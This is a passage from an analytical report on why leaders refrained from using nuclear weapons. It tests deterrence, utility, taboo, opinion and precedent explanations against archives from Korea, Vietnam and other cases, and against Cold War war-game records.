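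Silence can also end when circumstances change. If officials didn't discuss using nuclear weapons because the weapons weren't useful, they should raise the option again once engineers offer one better suited to the targets. The interest in small nuclear weapons among George W. Bush's officials after 2001 fits this pattern. At least, those officials had not absorbed a taboo so deeply that the subject never occurred to them.

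### Other countries' files

American records are released slowly and incompletely, but they are far better than what most other nuclear-armed states have opened. This matters because those states fought several of the wars that are hardest to explain by deterrence.

| State | What researchers can read | What is mostly closed or missing | War or crisis affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Some Politburo papers, notes of leadership meetings from 1954 to 1964, Warsaw Pact files in Eastern Europe | Military planning files in Moscow | Afghanistan |
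| Britain | Many cabinet and defence papers | Some files on the nuclear programme, prime ministers' letters to submarine commanders | Falklands |
| China | Some foreign ministry files up to 1965, many of which officials closed again from about 2012 | Files of the party leadership and the army | Vietnam, 1979 |
| Israel | Censored records of the 1973 war, interviews, American intelligence papers | Nearly everything about its own weapons | Egypt and Syria, 1973 |

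For Afghanistan, the lack of any record of a nuclear discussion is very weak evidence that there was none. If the chance of release in the calculation above is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the silence raises the probability that there was no discussion from 50 per cent to only about 51. The published Politburo papers give some reason to think that the political leaders never debated it, but they reveal little about what the General Staff may have studied. Files from former Soviet allies mostly concern plans for a war with NATO, so they help with a different question. In 2005, for example, Poland opened a 1979 exercise plan that included nuclear strikes across Western Europe.

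Israel shows how misleading official silence can be. Its government has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. But in 2008 Arnan Azaryahu, a former aide to the minister Yisrael Galili, described a meeting on the second day of the 1973 war to the historian Avner Cohen. He said that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration and that Golda Meir had refused. Azaryahu was not in the room, he was speaking 35 years later, and his account doesn't establish her main reason for refusing.

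Historians learn much of what they know about Israel's programme from American files. For example, a 1960 intelligence report listed in the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Vault Project Postings* said that an Israeli nuclear site was for weapons. Even these files have gaps. The National Security Archive's *Recent Nuclear Declassifications and Denials* (2023) criticises the Pentagon for still withholding 1963 records about Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site.

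Britain is more open, but slow to disclose. Ships sailed to the Falklands in 1982 carrying nuclear depth charges, but the Ministry of Defence did not confirm this until 2003. Opened files can also become unavailable again. In a case decided by Britain's information regulator, the ICO (2020), the ministry said some files on the nuclear programme were at the National Archives awaiting return for a security review. The ministry refused to disclose the files it did hold because of the work involved, and the regulator allowed this.

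### Letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and nobody can give orders. Parallel Parliament's *Trident Missiles* (2015) reproduces a written answer in which the prime minister confirmed that writing these letters is one of a new leader's first tasks.

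The letters would be unusually good evidence of motive. The writer expects nobody to read them unless deterrence has already failed, so he has no reason to use them to frighten an enemy or please voters. If he told the commanders not to fire, fear of retaliation or public opinion would be an unlikely reason. He might think retaliation wrong or merely pointless, and a sentence of explanation could show which. But the letters concern retaliation for a nuclear attack, and a leader willing to retaliate might still refuse to use the weapons first.

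Press accounts often claim that officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office. Official statements confirm only part of this. According to *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026), the Ministry of Defence said in July 2026 that letters on the submarines are not retained once new ones replace them. The ministry added that the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters, had said in 2015 that it did not hold those of previous prime ministers. Neither department has said whether anyone opens the old letters or how the letters are disposed of.

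In *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM's nuke orders*, Pashby (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office admitted in August 2026 that it holds information about the options open to a prime minister, but refused to release it on grounds of national security. That information might show which orders officials thought a prime minister could reasonably give, but not which one any prime minister chose.

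A few leaders have talked about their decisions. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, later told an interviewer that he would have given the order if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself. This suggests that a leader can be morally horrified by using the weapons and still be willing to do it. But this is a retired politician's recollection, and the document that could have confirmed it is presumably gone.

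### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Russia's war in Ukraine is the most important recent case, and historians have no archive for it. In November 2022 the *New York Times* reported, citing American officials, that senior Russian commanders had discussed, without President Putin, when and how Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. In September 2024 the CIA director, William Burns, said there had been a genuine risk of nuclear use in the autumn of 2022. American officials had worried most that Russian forces around Kherson would collapse. Those forces withdrew across the Dnipro river in November 2022 without collapsing, so Putin may never have had to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

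Putin said in October 2022 that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no sense, politically or militarily. Taken literally, this supports the utility explanation. But he was speaking in public after months of nuclear hints, and he needed good relations with China and India, which both opposed nuclear use. The United States had also warned of catastrophic consequences. His statement is therefore consistent with the deterrence, utility and opinion explanations, and with the possibility that he never seriously considered a strike.

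The American reports have their own selection problems. Intelligence agencies can intercept a conversation about nuclear weapons but not a general's private decision not to raise the subject, so their evidence overstates how often officers discussed nuclear use relative to how often they avoided it. The officials who described the intelligence also had reason to show that their warnings had worked.

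Leaks are another substitute for archives. In 2024 the *Financial Times* described 29 secret Russian military files, dating from 2008 to 2014, that discussed the conditions for using tactical nuclear weapons. Darnton (2021), in *The Provenance Problem*, warns that leaked documents raise doubts about their authenticity and who selected them. He found 116 articles in 20 leading journals that appeared to cite leaked material directly. Of 60 peer-reviewed articles that cited identifiable American diplomatic cables, half cited only one of the roughly 250,000 available.

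If the Russian files are genuine, they are good evidence that Russian officers treated nuclear use as a practical military question before 2014. But they cannot explain a decision that Putin made, or avoided making, in 2022. If he rejected a strike in conversation with one or two advisers, there may be no document for a future Russian government to release.

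## Testing the explanations on the records of Korea and Vietnam

The American records of Korea and Vietnam have gaps, but they are good enough to test the explanations against one another. Both wars went badly enough for officials to consider nuclear weapons. In both, the enemy had nuclear-armed backers, so deterrence is a possible explanation too. The table lists seven kinds of document and what each should contain if a given explanation were the main reason for restraint.

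| Document | Deterrence | Utility | Taboo | Opinion | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target studies | Good targets, rejected because of the likely reply | Few good targets, with new interest when better ones appear | No study, or a favourable one that leaders ignore | Secret studies that stop if word gets out | Good targets, rejected because of later wars |
| Stockpile and deployment orders | Bombs held back for the main nuclear opponent | Bombs moved forward when they suit the fighting | Bombs kept out of the war even when plentiful | Bombs moved secretly or not at all | No clear prediction |
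| Intelligence estimates of retaliation | Leaders become readier when the estimated risk falls | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Interest in what other states might copy |
| Legal reviews | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Leaders refuse even when lawyers approve | A legal case written for the public | Worry about what the argument would permit others |
| Allied consultations | Allies fear becoming targets | Talks about bases and flight paths | Leaders refuse even if allies agree | Leaders become readier if allies agree | Talks about rules for later wars |
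| Private polling | Little interest | Little interest | Little interest | Leaders ask for polls and follow them | Little interest |
| Drafts and marginal notes | Warnings about Moscow or Beijing | Figures on damage and cost | The option struck out without figures | Notes on secrecy and wording | Remarks about the example set |

The legal reviews among these documents would probably tell us little. Tannenwald notes in her 2005 article that American legal analyses repeatedly defended nuclear use as lawful if it was defensive, so a president looking for a reason to refuse would not have got one from his lawyers.

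A document's wording can also be ambiguous. *Restraints at the Nuclear Brink* (Costlow 2023) lists seven reasons why a state might not use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear enemy. One is that using them would be out of proportion to the state's political aims. An official who called a strike disproportionate might have meant that the state would lose more than it gained by destroying the target, which is the utility explanation, or that it would be wrong to kill so many people, which is closer to the taboo.

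Officials usually gave several reasons at once, so a single document rarely shows which one was decisive. Periods when one restraint eased while the others stayed in place can help identify it. For example, if officials held back in 1950 because they had too few bombs, they should have become more willing to use them as the stockpile grew. If the shortage was only an excuse, they should have continued to hold back and given a different reason.

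### Korea: too few bombs and too few targets

In 1950 the Joint Chiefs objected that the stockpile was small, that targets were lacking and that the effect of a strike was doubtful. These are mostly the objections that the utility explanation predicts. The Chiefs also wanted to save the bombs for a possible war in Europe, which mattered more to them than Korea.

Other officers thought there were plenty of targets. Tannenwald points out that people tended to find good targets if they wanted to use the weapons and none if they didn't. Hardly anyone argued that there were good targets but that the weapons should not be used. This suggests that some officers' opinions of the targets depended on what they already thought of the weapons.

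However, American forces did face practical difficulties in using nuclear weapons in Korea. In March 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University told General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander, that there were many large targets but his forces were badly prepared to attack them. That autumn, Operation Hudson Harbor confirmed how hard it would be to find large groups of enemy troops in time to bomb them. Tannenwald thinks that Truman's dislike of the weapons had slowed planning for battlefield use, so the taboo may have contributed to the lack of preparation.

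### Korea: world opinion and the order to Ridgway

The State Department officer who warned about world opinion in November 1950 wrote that people saw the atomic bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". His objection did not depend on what the bomb would achieve militarily. But he worked in the bureau for the Far East, and predicting foreign reactions was part of his job, so we should expect such a memo even if his superiors had other reasons for not using the bomb.

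The Joint Chiefs made the same point, and this is more informative because soldiers had less reason to bring up foreign opinion unless they thought it mattered. At the end of November, the Chiefs advised against using atomic weapons except in the most compelling military circumstances, citing world opinion and the risk of escalation as well as battlefield conditions.

Truman's slip at his press conference that month brought Attlee to Washington and led to complaints that the United States would use weapons of mass destruction on Asians but not on Europeans. A State Department survey completed in February 1951 found that Europeans were still generally hostile to the weapons. So allied opinion had probably not softened much when Ridgway received his conditional strike authority two months later.

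The Chinese air attack that would have triggered a strike would also have eased several restraints at once. The United States would not have been the side that widened the war, the air bases in Manchuria would have been obvious targets, and allies would have found a strike easier to accept. The order therefore does not show which of these restraints had mattered most until then. Ridgway later called nuclear use "the ultimate in immorality" unless it was in retaliation or for national survival. He may have thought that a strike under his orders would count as retaliation.

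### The Yalu dam and Dean Rusk's memory

The best evidence that Truman refused to use a nuclear weapon that would have been militarily useful comes from Dean Rusk, who was assistant secretary of state for the Far East during the war. Some of Truman's advisers wanted to destroy a large dam on the Yalu River, on the border of North Korea and China. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, flew over it and dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal, which only scarred the dam's surface. He reported that only nuclear weapons would destroy it, but according to Rusk, "Truman refused."

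This counts against the utility explanation, because there was a target that conventional weapons could not destroy. But it does not establish the taboo explanation. Truman may have refused because an atomic strike on the Chinese border could have widened the war, or because allies would surely have objected. Rusk published the story about forty years later, and in the passage Tannenwald quotes he does not say why Truman refused.

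His other recollections mix several reasons. He said that an all-out war on China would have meant destroying its cities, that Americans "would have worn the mark of Cain for generations", and that the political effect would have been devastating. He added that Truman never spent an instant thinking about it. This may be true of destroying China's cities, but Truman and his advisers did discuss atomic weapons on and off during the first year of the war. They also took at least minimal steps to move atomic bombers to bases within reach of Korea.

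Truman's own account is no clearer. He later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people, then added that he could not order a third world war. The first reason is moral, while the second could reflect a moral objection, fear of Soviet retaliation or both.

### Korea: what happened when the stockpile grew

The American stockpile more than quadrupled between 1949 and 1953, so the shortage was over by the time Eisenhower took office. Most of the other restraints remained. The allies still objected, Chinese troops were well dug in, and the Soviet arsenal was growing.

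Officials did become more willing to use the weapons. The National Security Council discussed them seven times in the spring of 1953. On 20 May it approved the Joint Chiefs' contingency plan for a major attack on China, including atomic strikes, if the peace talks broke down. General Collins, the army chief of staff, explained that American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions, making them better targets for atomic weapons. The plan was not due to take effect until the following year. A few weeks after the Council approved it, China agreed to acceptable terms, and a truce soon followed.

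This suggests that the shortage of bombs had been a real restraint in 1950. The Chiefs' doubts about targets also look sincere. In May 1953 they still doubted the weapons would be much use inside Korea, but thought using them outside it would be "highly advantageous". If they had been citing poor targets to hide moral reluctance, they would probably not have proposed atomic strikes on China.

But other things had changed besides the stockpile. Smaller battlefield weapons were now available, the war had reached a stalemate, and Eisenhower disliked nuclear weapons much less than Truman did. Some evidence from Truman's last months suggests that the larger stockpile was not enough on its own. In late 1952 General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the armed forces' special weapons project, was disappointed that the government had not used nuclear weapons in Korea. He had urged each of the three service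 chiefs to support their use and found them "lukewarm", although the stockpile had been growing. So the new president was probably an important part of the change.

The Korean documents weaken the precedent explanation most. Tannenwald finds little evidence that officials worried about the long-term consequences of showing that nuclear weapons were usable. The records also weaken any claim that a moral prohibition ruled out nuclear use in all circumstances, because two governments approved plans to use the weapons under certain conditions. Fear of Moscow restrained American leaders at first, but it eased as they saw how cautious the Soviet Union was.

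The documents do not show how much utility and opinion each mattered in 1950, since the Chiefs cited both. They also do not show whether Truman would have refused on moral grounds alone. The most useful missing document would be a note of his reasons for sparing the dam, written at the time. If it recorded that he refused because the strike would be wrong, and did not mention China, Moscow or the allies, the taboo explanation would have much better support from the Korean War than it does now.

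### Vietnam: plenty of weapons

By the Vietnam War, the United States no longer had a shortage of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald (2003) reports in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, a draft chapter of her later book, that it had about 2,400 of them in Guam, Okinawa, the Philippines and Taiwan by the beginning of 1963. The number on land in the Pacific reached about 3,200 in mid-1967. Military plans for a major war in the region included nuclear options, although there were no nuclear weapons in Vietnam itself.

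In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote a memo questioning American policy in Vietnam. He saw that one of the reasons for restraint in Korea no longer applied. He warned that people who wanted to use nuclear weapons could say that the United States had lacked battlefield ones in 1950, "yet we do have them today". He also expected that if a ground war with China caused heavy casualties, the American people would not accept the frustrations of another war like Korea.

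Ball's memo is hard to fit with a simple version of the opinion explanation, because he expected pressure for nuclear use at home and horror at it abroad. The explanation has to specify whose opinion restrained the president. Tannenwald reports that Johnson never asked his senior advisers how much Americans would support using the bomb in Vietnam. This is only weak evidence that voters weren't the reason he held back, because he had made nuclear caution a theme of his 1964 campaign and may have thought he already knew the answer.

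The memo is better evidence that officials cared about foreign opinion and precedent. Ball devoted more than a dozen paragraphs to the political damage that using the bomb would do. He argued that using even one weapon would free the Soviet Union from the inhibitions world opinion had imposed on it. He seems to have assumed the weapons would be militarily useful. Rusk and McNamara rejected Ball's criticism of conventional bombing, but Tannenwald thinks they probably sympathised with his argument about nuclear weapons.

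Intelligence estimates give some idea of how much officials feared escalation. Analysts consistently judged that neither China nor the Soviet Union was likely to intervene unless the United States invaded North Vietnam with a large force, bombed China or attacked Soviet supply ships. The Joint Chiefs also thought the risks were low and pressed for a wider war. Johnson and McNamara still wanted to keep the war limited, because they thought even a small chance of catastrophe was too high.

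If fear of nuclear retaliation had been the main restraint, these estimates might have made Johnson more willing to consider nuclear weapons, but there is no sign that they did. McGeorge Bundy later recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply played very little part. However, the estimates contained no assurance that an American nuclear strike would be safe. Ball and Vice President Hubert Humphrey both thought that Moscow would have to respond if the United States used nuclear weapons against China.

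Tannenwald concludes that leaders worried more about a large conventional war with China. This fear still supports the deterrence explanation as defined here, at least after China tested its first bomb in October 1964, because leaders then feared escalation by a nuclear-armed state. But the taboo could have increased the fear. Tannenwald argues that officials would have worried less about escalation if they had seen a small nuclear weapon as just another weapon.

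### The JASON study

The only known systematic study of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam came from JASON, a group of scientists who spent their summers working on defence problems for the Pentagon. In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (1967), Dyson, Gomer and colleagues considered what would happen if the United States used nuclear weapons only against military targets in the war zone. They avoided moral and political judgements as far as they could.

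They found some good targets. Nuclear weapons would destroy bridges much more reliably than conventional bombs, and would quickly put North Vietnam's ten working airfields out of action. Large groups of troops fighting in the open would also be vulnerable. In earlier war games, each strike on such troops had caused about 100 casualties.

The Vietnamese communists usually moved in small groups under forest cover. In one American exercise, an aircraft flew eight sorties in search of military targets and found none. Enemy troops in Vietnam were therefore hard to destroy because they were hard to find, and bigger bombs would not have helped much.

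Several hundred large weapons could block the supply trails by knocking down trees, but the scientists guessed that 50,000 men could reopen many of the routes in a month or two. Further strikes would achieve much less because, they wrote, "a tree can only be blown down once." They also cited a RAND estimate that one nuclear weapon was equivalent to about 12 conventional bombing sorties. At that rate, replacing the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam with nuclear strikes would take about 3,000 weapons a year.

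American forces would also be in much greater danger than the enemy if the Soviet Union gave nuclear weapons to the communists. The American forces were concentrated in 14 main bases with about 70 target areas. The scientists estimated that around 100 weapons, each somewhat less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, could practically destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam. They also feared setting an example for guerrillas elsewhere, and thought that using nuclear weapons might weaken the barriers to proliferation.

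The scientists concluded that using nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage if it alone used them, and would do it serious military harm if the enemy could retaliate. In *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*, Kucia reports a different conclusion, that using them had no military advantage "commensurate with its political cost". The study uses those words to describe an opinion already widespread among experts and the public, which the scientists wanted to check because it usually rested on intuition.

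This study supports the utility explanation in that it suggests nuclear weapons would have been little use against guerrillas. Valentine similarly argues that leaders struggled to find an effective use for them. But the study's origins make it harder to treat as evidence of motives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official say in 1966 that it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time". He and three colleagues were appalled and decided to study the question. One of those colleagues, Steven Weinberg, remembered only a rumour that someone in the government was pushing for nuclear use.

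Weinberg later told Tannenwald that his objections were ethical and political, but that he also expected there to be a good military case against the weapons. The scientists made the military case because they thought it would persuade the Pentagon. A historian who had only the report might conclude that they opposed nuclear use because it would not work, when at least one of them objected mainly for other reasons.

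There is also little evidence that the study changed anyone's mind. Seymour Deitchman, who worked for the institute that supported JASON, thought McNamara probably heard a briefing on it in the late summer of 1966. McNamara did not remember one, and said he was already totally opposed to using the weapons. Deitchman recalled that talk in the Pentagon of nuclear strikes on mountain passes had stopped by that autumn. The study may have helped to end that talk, but McNamara could have ended it without the study.

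### Khe Sanh, February 1968

In January 1968 some 15,000 to 20,000 North Vietnamese troops surrounded about 6,000 American marines at Khe Sanh, in the far north of South Vietnam. Enemy troops rarely gathered in such numbers in one area. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, later wrote that the surrounding region was almost uninhabited, so a nuclear strike would have killed few civilians. Two common objections to using nuclear weapons, the lack of good targets and the danger to civilians, were therefore weaker than usual.

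Commanders responded by preparing a secret plan for nuclear use, codenamed Fracture Jaw. *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Milonopoulos, 2018) reconstructs what happened from papers in Johnson's presidential library.

| Date in 1968 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January | Robert Ginsburgh, a military aide at the White House, warns General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that the nuclear question will come up if Khe Sanh becomes desperate |
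| 1 February | Wheeler asks the commanders about targets and planning. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, replies that a group on Okinawa is already working on a plan |
| 2 February | Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, urges Johnson to have Wheeler keep the Chiefs from raising the issue. Johnson telephones Wheeler |
| 3 February | Rostow tells Johnson he had not expected formal planning and takes the blame |
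| 7 February | Sharp reports that the Okinawa group's plan has the details needed to carry it out |
| 9 February | Senator Eugene McCarthy says publicly that he knows of demands for nuclear use. Senator William Fulbright asks Rusk about nuclear specialists visiting Vietnam |
| 10 February | Westmoreland approves his part of the plan. Within hours, Wheeler tells Sharp not to forward any plans unless the Chiefs ask for them or the situation becomes critical |
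| 12 February | Sharp orders Westmoreland to stop all planning and keep its existence secret |

The commanders behaved much as the utility explanation predicts. Westmoreland's willingness to use nuclear weapons depended on what was happening on the battlefield. He said that he did not need them in the present situation because he had enough conventional firepower, but that nuclear or chemical weapons would be "active candidates" if the fighting near the border changed dramatically.

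The timing of the cancellation supports the opinion explanation. Planning continued for a week after Johnson's call to Wheeler, but Wheeler restrained it within a day or so of the senators' intervention, and Sharp ended it two days later. Milonopoulos thinks publicity triggered the cancellation. An aide, Tom Johnson, recalled that the president was "extraordinarily upset" when he learned about the planning and forcefully ordered it to stop.

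Publicity explains when the planning stopped better than it explains why Johnson objected to it. Rostow was trying to spare Johnson the question on 2 February, a week before the senators spoke out. Tannenwald suggests that Rostow's apology the next day was partly a response to hints in the press, while Milonopoulos thinks Rostow was answering a question from Johnson. If Tannenwald is right, concern about publicity began before the senators spoke out. Johnson could also have foreseen an uproar.

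*The Top American General In Vietnam Considered Using Nukes During The Siege*, a later Task & Purpose article that draws on *New York Times* reporting, adds a different reason for the cancellation, Johnson's fear of "a wider war". This would support the deterrence explanation if he meant a war with China or the Soviet Union. But Rostow's memo of 2 February, as Milonopoulos quotes it, mentions only the desire to avoid a request for nuclear weapons and contains no explanation of what would be wrong with granting one.

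Johnson never had to decide whether to lose Khe Sanh or use nuclear weapons. He made sure that Westmoreland had enough conventional forces, and B-52 bombers eventually dropped more than 100,000 tons of explosives on a battlefield of five square miles. He also allowed troops to fire new fragmentation shells that the government had kept secret. So he tolerated enormous destruction at Khe Sanh and objected specifically to nuclear weapons. But the secrecy of the nuclear planning is not good evidence of a nuclear taboo, because the government was secretive about some conventional weapons too.

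Ginsburgh's memos give reason not to take the word "unthinkable" literally. In September 1967 he listed seven ways to make faster progress in the war. The last, which he called "virtually unthinkable", was to create a wasteland in part of North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons. Less than five months later he asked Wheeler whether to study nuclear targets around Khe Sanh. He may have objected to the wasteland rather than to all nuclear use, or the danger to the marines may have changed his mind.

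### What the later releases change

In her 1999 article, Tannenwald wrote that Kennedy and Johnson gave little serious consideration to nuclear options in Vietnam. She already knew about the study group for Khe Sanh but believed Washington had quickly shut it down. The JASON study became public in 2003, and the government declassified the Fracture Jaw memos in 2014.

Her judgement still seems right about Johnson, since nothing in these papers shows that he wanted to use nuclear weapons or came close to ordering a strike. Her judgement is less accurate about his commanders, who had a workable plan and kept developing it after he made his reluctance known to Wheeler. Her claim that even analysing nuclear options was practically taboo also looks too strong. Besides the JASON study, the CIA wrote a memorandum on using nuclear weapons in Vietnam in March 1966, and the agency too concluded that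 the political damage would far outweigh the military benefits.

Milonopoulos sees the episode as something of a success for the taboo, because the president was committed to avoiding nuclear use. But the episode also suggests that the taboo was much weaker among senior officers, or at least did not stop them from planning. American restraint therefore depended heavily on who was president.

The change from Johnson to Nixon in January 1969 is therefore a useful test. Nixon was personally much less reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but most of the political obstacles remained. In February the Joint Chiefs sent the White House five options for pressuring North Vietnam. One included atomic, biological or chemical weapons, but the Chiefs warned that Congress, the public, Japan and Okinawa would react strongly. Kissinger decided against taking such risks at that time.

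Later that year Kissinger's staff worked on a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam, codenamed Duck Hook. Kissinger told them that the administration's policy was not to use nuclear weapons, but he did not rule out using one to block a railway pass to China if nothing else would work. Nixon cancelled the attack that autumn. In his memoirs he suggested that protests against the war had undermined it, while a member of Kissinger's staff recalled that Nixon doubted the attack would succeed militarily. The plan was mostly conventional, so neither account shows why he did not use nuclear weapons. But the episode suggests that the United States could refrain from using them even under a president who did not think using them was wrong.

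The Vietnam records weaken the explanation that leaders held back mainly because they feared nuclear retaliation. They also weaken the simplest version of the utility explanation, because the military saw uses for the weapons at Khe Sanh and in a war with China, though far fewer against guerrillas. The precedent explanation fits these records better than it fits those from Korea. Ball and the JASON scientists both worried about the precedent American use would set, and Johnson had stressed the years of non-use in his 1964 speech.

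The documents do not show how much Johnson was influenced by his own moral objections and how much by concern about precedent, public reaction or a wider war. The most useful missing document would be a record of his telephone call to Wheeler on the evening of 2 February 1968. Milonopoulos found no record from the time of Johnson's reaction to Westmoreland's reply, which kept the nuclear option open. Johnson was speaking privately, a week before the senators made the issue public, to the general whose advice he would have needed to reject. If he told Wheeler why he did not want to be asked, his words would be better evidence of his motives than any historians now have.

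## Evidence from war games

War games often leave a record of people's reasons for holding back, which is missing for Johnson's call to Wheeler. In a political-military war game, teams play governments in an invented crisis while referees decide what follows from each move. Afterwards the players explain their decisions, and in many American games during the Cold War someone took notes.

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) used the records of 26 such games, which American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972. The games provide many more cases than the handful of wars in which a president had a serious reason to consider nuclear use. Some players, including McGeorge Bundy, also advised presidents in real crises. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik 2019) explains that the records are also easier to declassify, because censors protect the real capabilities of weapons but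 have little reason to hide hypothetical decisions.

Players in a war game know that nobody will die, but many still took the games seriously. During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, compared it with games Schelling had run a few months earlier and said that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". About 65 per cent of 77 participants in games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement. Rautenbach reports in *Play to prevent* that people in games behave more like their real counterparts than people answering surveys do.

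The lack of real stakes could make players more willing to use nuclear weapons, because nobody will be hurt, or less willing, because no real soldiers are about to be overrun.

### Twenty-six games

Players used nuclear weapons in only two of the 26 games. They held back against opponents with and without nuclear weapons, even when a strike would have brought a tactical advantage. In both games where players used nuclear weapons, American troops were facing serious defeat, and the participants later regretted using them. This fits the exceptions that Rusk and Haig made for desperate situations.

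Pauly then looked for the reasons players gave. He extended Tannenwald's idea of taboo talk to five kinds of talk, which match the five explanations of non-use fairly well. Fear of retaliation, for example, counted as deterrence, and seeing no tactical need counted as practicality. A game could count under several kinds. The table shows the results as Ludvik reports them.

| Pauly's category | Closest explanation of non-use | Games in which it came up | Games in which it came up alone |
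|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Deterrence | 12 | 5 |
| Practicality | Utility | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation | Opinion | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | Taboo | 3 | 0 |
| Precedent | Precedent | 1 | 0 |

Ludvik gives the figure for ethics as three records in one place and "only two references" in another, but it is small either way. The figure for precedent is also small, which is a difficulty for Schelling's and Paul's explanations. Johnson publicly praised the years of non-use in 1964, in the middle of the period, but officials playing these games hardly ever mentioned them.

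The high figure for deterrence is less informative than it looks, because it depends on which crises the designers chose. If most games had pitted the United States against a state with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, players would have had less reason to discuss retaliation. Pauly's more useful finding is that players still held back when deterrence was not operating, and then spoke mainly of practicality and reputation.

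### Which reasons were enough

Ludvik points out that only deterrence and practicality appear in any game as the sole reason for not using nuclear weapons. Practicality was the sole reason once, in SIGMA I-64, a game about Vietnam. He concludes that either can prevent nuclear use on its own, while reputation, ethics and precedent might work only in combination with other reasons.

This is a sensible way to look for sufficient causes, but there are too few games to support strong conclusions. If ethical objections had a one-in-four chance of appearing alone whenever they appeared, the chance of never seeing them alone in three games would be 0.75³, or 42 per cent. For reputation, which appeared in eight games, the same assumption gives 10 per cent. The games therefore give some reason to doubt that reputation is often sufficient by itself, but almost no information about whether ethical objections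 are.

The players may have had other reasons even when the notes record only one. Once someone has said that Moscow would retaliate, the argument may end without anyone needing to add that the strike would also be wrong.

Ludvik also finds about a quarter of the codings debatable, though not necessarily wrong. In the 1972 game EPSILON 72, participants reported that none of them saw "any real role for nuclear weapons" in the limited fighting they faced, and that nobody could promise the conflict would not escalate. Pauly coded the passage as deterrence, but Ludvik would have coded it as practicality as well as deterrence. Players in another game, DETEX, did not see how nuclear bombing could deter further attack. Pauly coded that as ambiguous, although it sounds like practicality.

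If both passages counted as practicality, that category could rise from 9 games to 11, nearly level with deterrence, so the order of the top two categories is uncertain. The low figure for ethics seems more reliable, since neither disputed passage contains a moral argument.

DETEX deserves more attention than its ambiguous label suggests. Its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and risk-free as they could. If the players still held back because they doubted the weapons would work, their restraint is better evidence for the utility explanation than a dozen games in which a strike on the Soviet Union would have been suicidal.

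Other games may have given players no reason to use nuclear weapons. Pauly's appendix describes the first game in his set, POLEX I, only as a "Poland crisis". Ludvik observes that it could have been a war between the two alliances or something like the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, in which NATO did not intervene. If it was the latter, players who did not use nuclear weapons showed no particular restraint. A researcher who applied Mahoney and Goertz's possibility principle would have to read each original file and might be left with far fewer than 26 cases.

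In 1983, an American war game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. *Politically unthinkable* (2024) examines why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice, and argues that designers should include the political obstacles leaders face in real crises. Players in a scenario without angry allies or a hostile press have fewer reasons to hold back than a president would.

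### Officials and students

Pauly studied officials because the public does not make decisions about nuclear weapons, according to *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's announcement of one of his talks. The officials were much more cautious than the Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s.

The difference between officials and students has several possible explanations. Officials may have absorbed a norm that students had not. They may have known more about how wars escalate, or worried more about how they would look to colleagues they would see again. The students may just have been having fun. The difference is a reason not to assume that leaders think like other people, but it is little help in determining whether the taboo, deterrence or opinion restrains them.

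Ludvik argues that if a taboo had been entrenched in officials' minds, the records of the games should contain clear references to it. He takes the near absence of such references across the games as a sign that most policymakers hardly shared the taboo. Pauly is more cautious. He finds that officials rarely argued that nuclear weapons were immoral, but that they were sensitive to whether nuclear use was appropriate and felt a common responsibility to avoid nuclear war. They worried about what allies, voters and their peers would think. That worry fits the opinion explanation as defined in this report, although it doesn't explain why their peers would have objected.

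### Moral restraint without moral talk

As with silence in the archives, the absence of moral talk counts against the taboo only if officials with moral objections would probably have voiced them. Suppose, for illustration, that someone would voice a moral objection in 30 per cent of games if such objections influenced the players, and that someone would still mention ethics in 10 per cent if they did not. If the games are independent, three mentions in 26 games would be about 12 times as likely if moral objections had no influence. But if professional habit made people reluctant to moralise, and the 30 per cent were really 15, the result would be about equally likely either way and would be almost no evidence against the taboo.

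Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, argues that professional habit did this. He compares two mid-1950s games, both called the Cold War Game, from rival divisions of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force.

The mathematicians ran the first games. Their players jointly managed 19 countries with simple five-commodity economies and recorded their moves on boards that everyone could see. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, described a player as "something like an analogue computer" that receives stimuli and produces decisions. These players used nuclear weapons several times. In one early game, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and a player representing an imaginary Middle Eastern power then occupied both countries.

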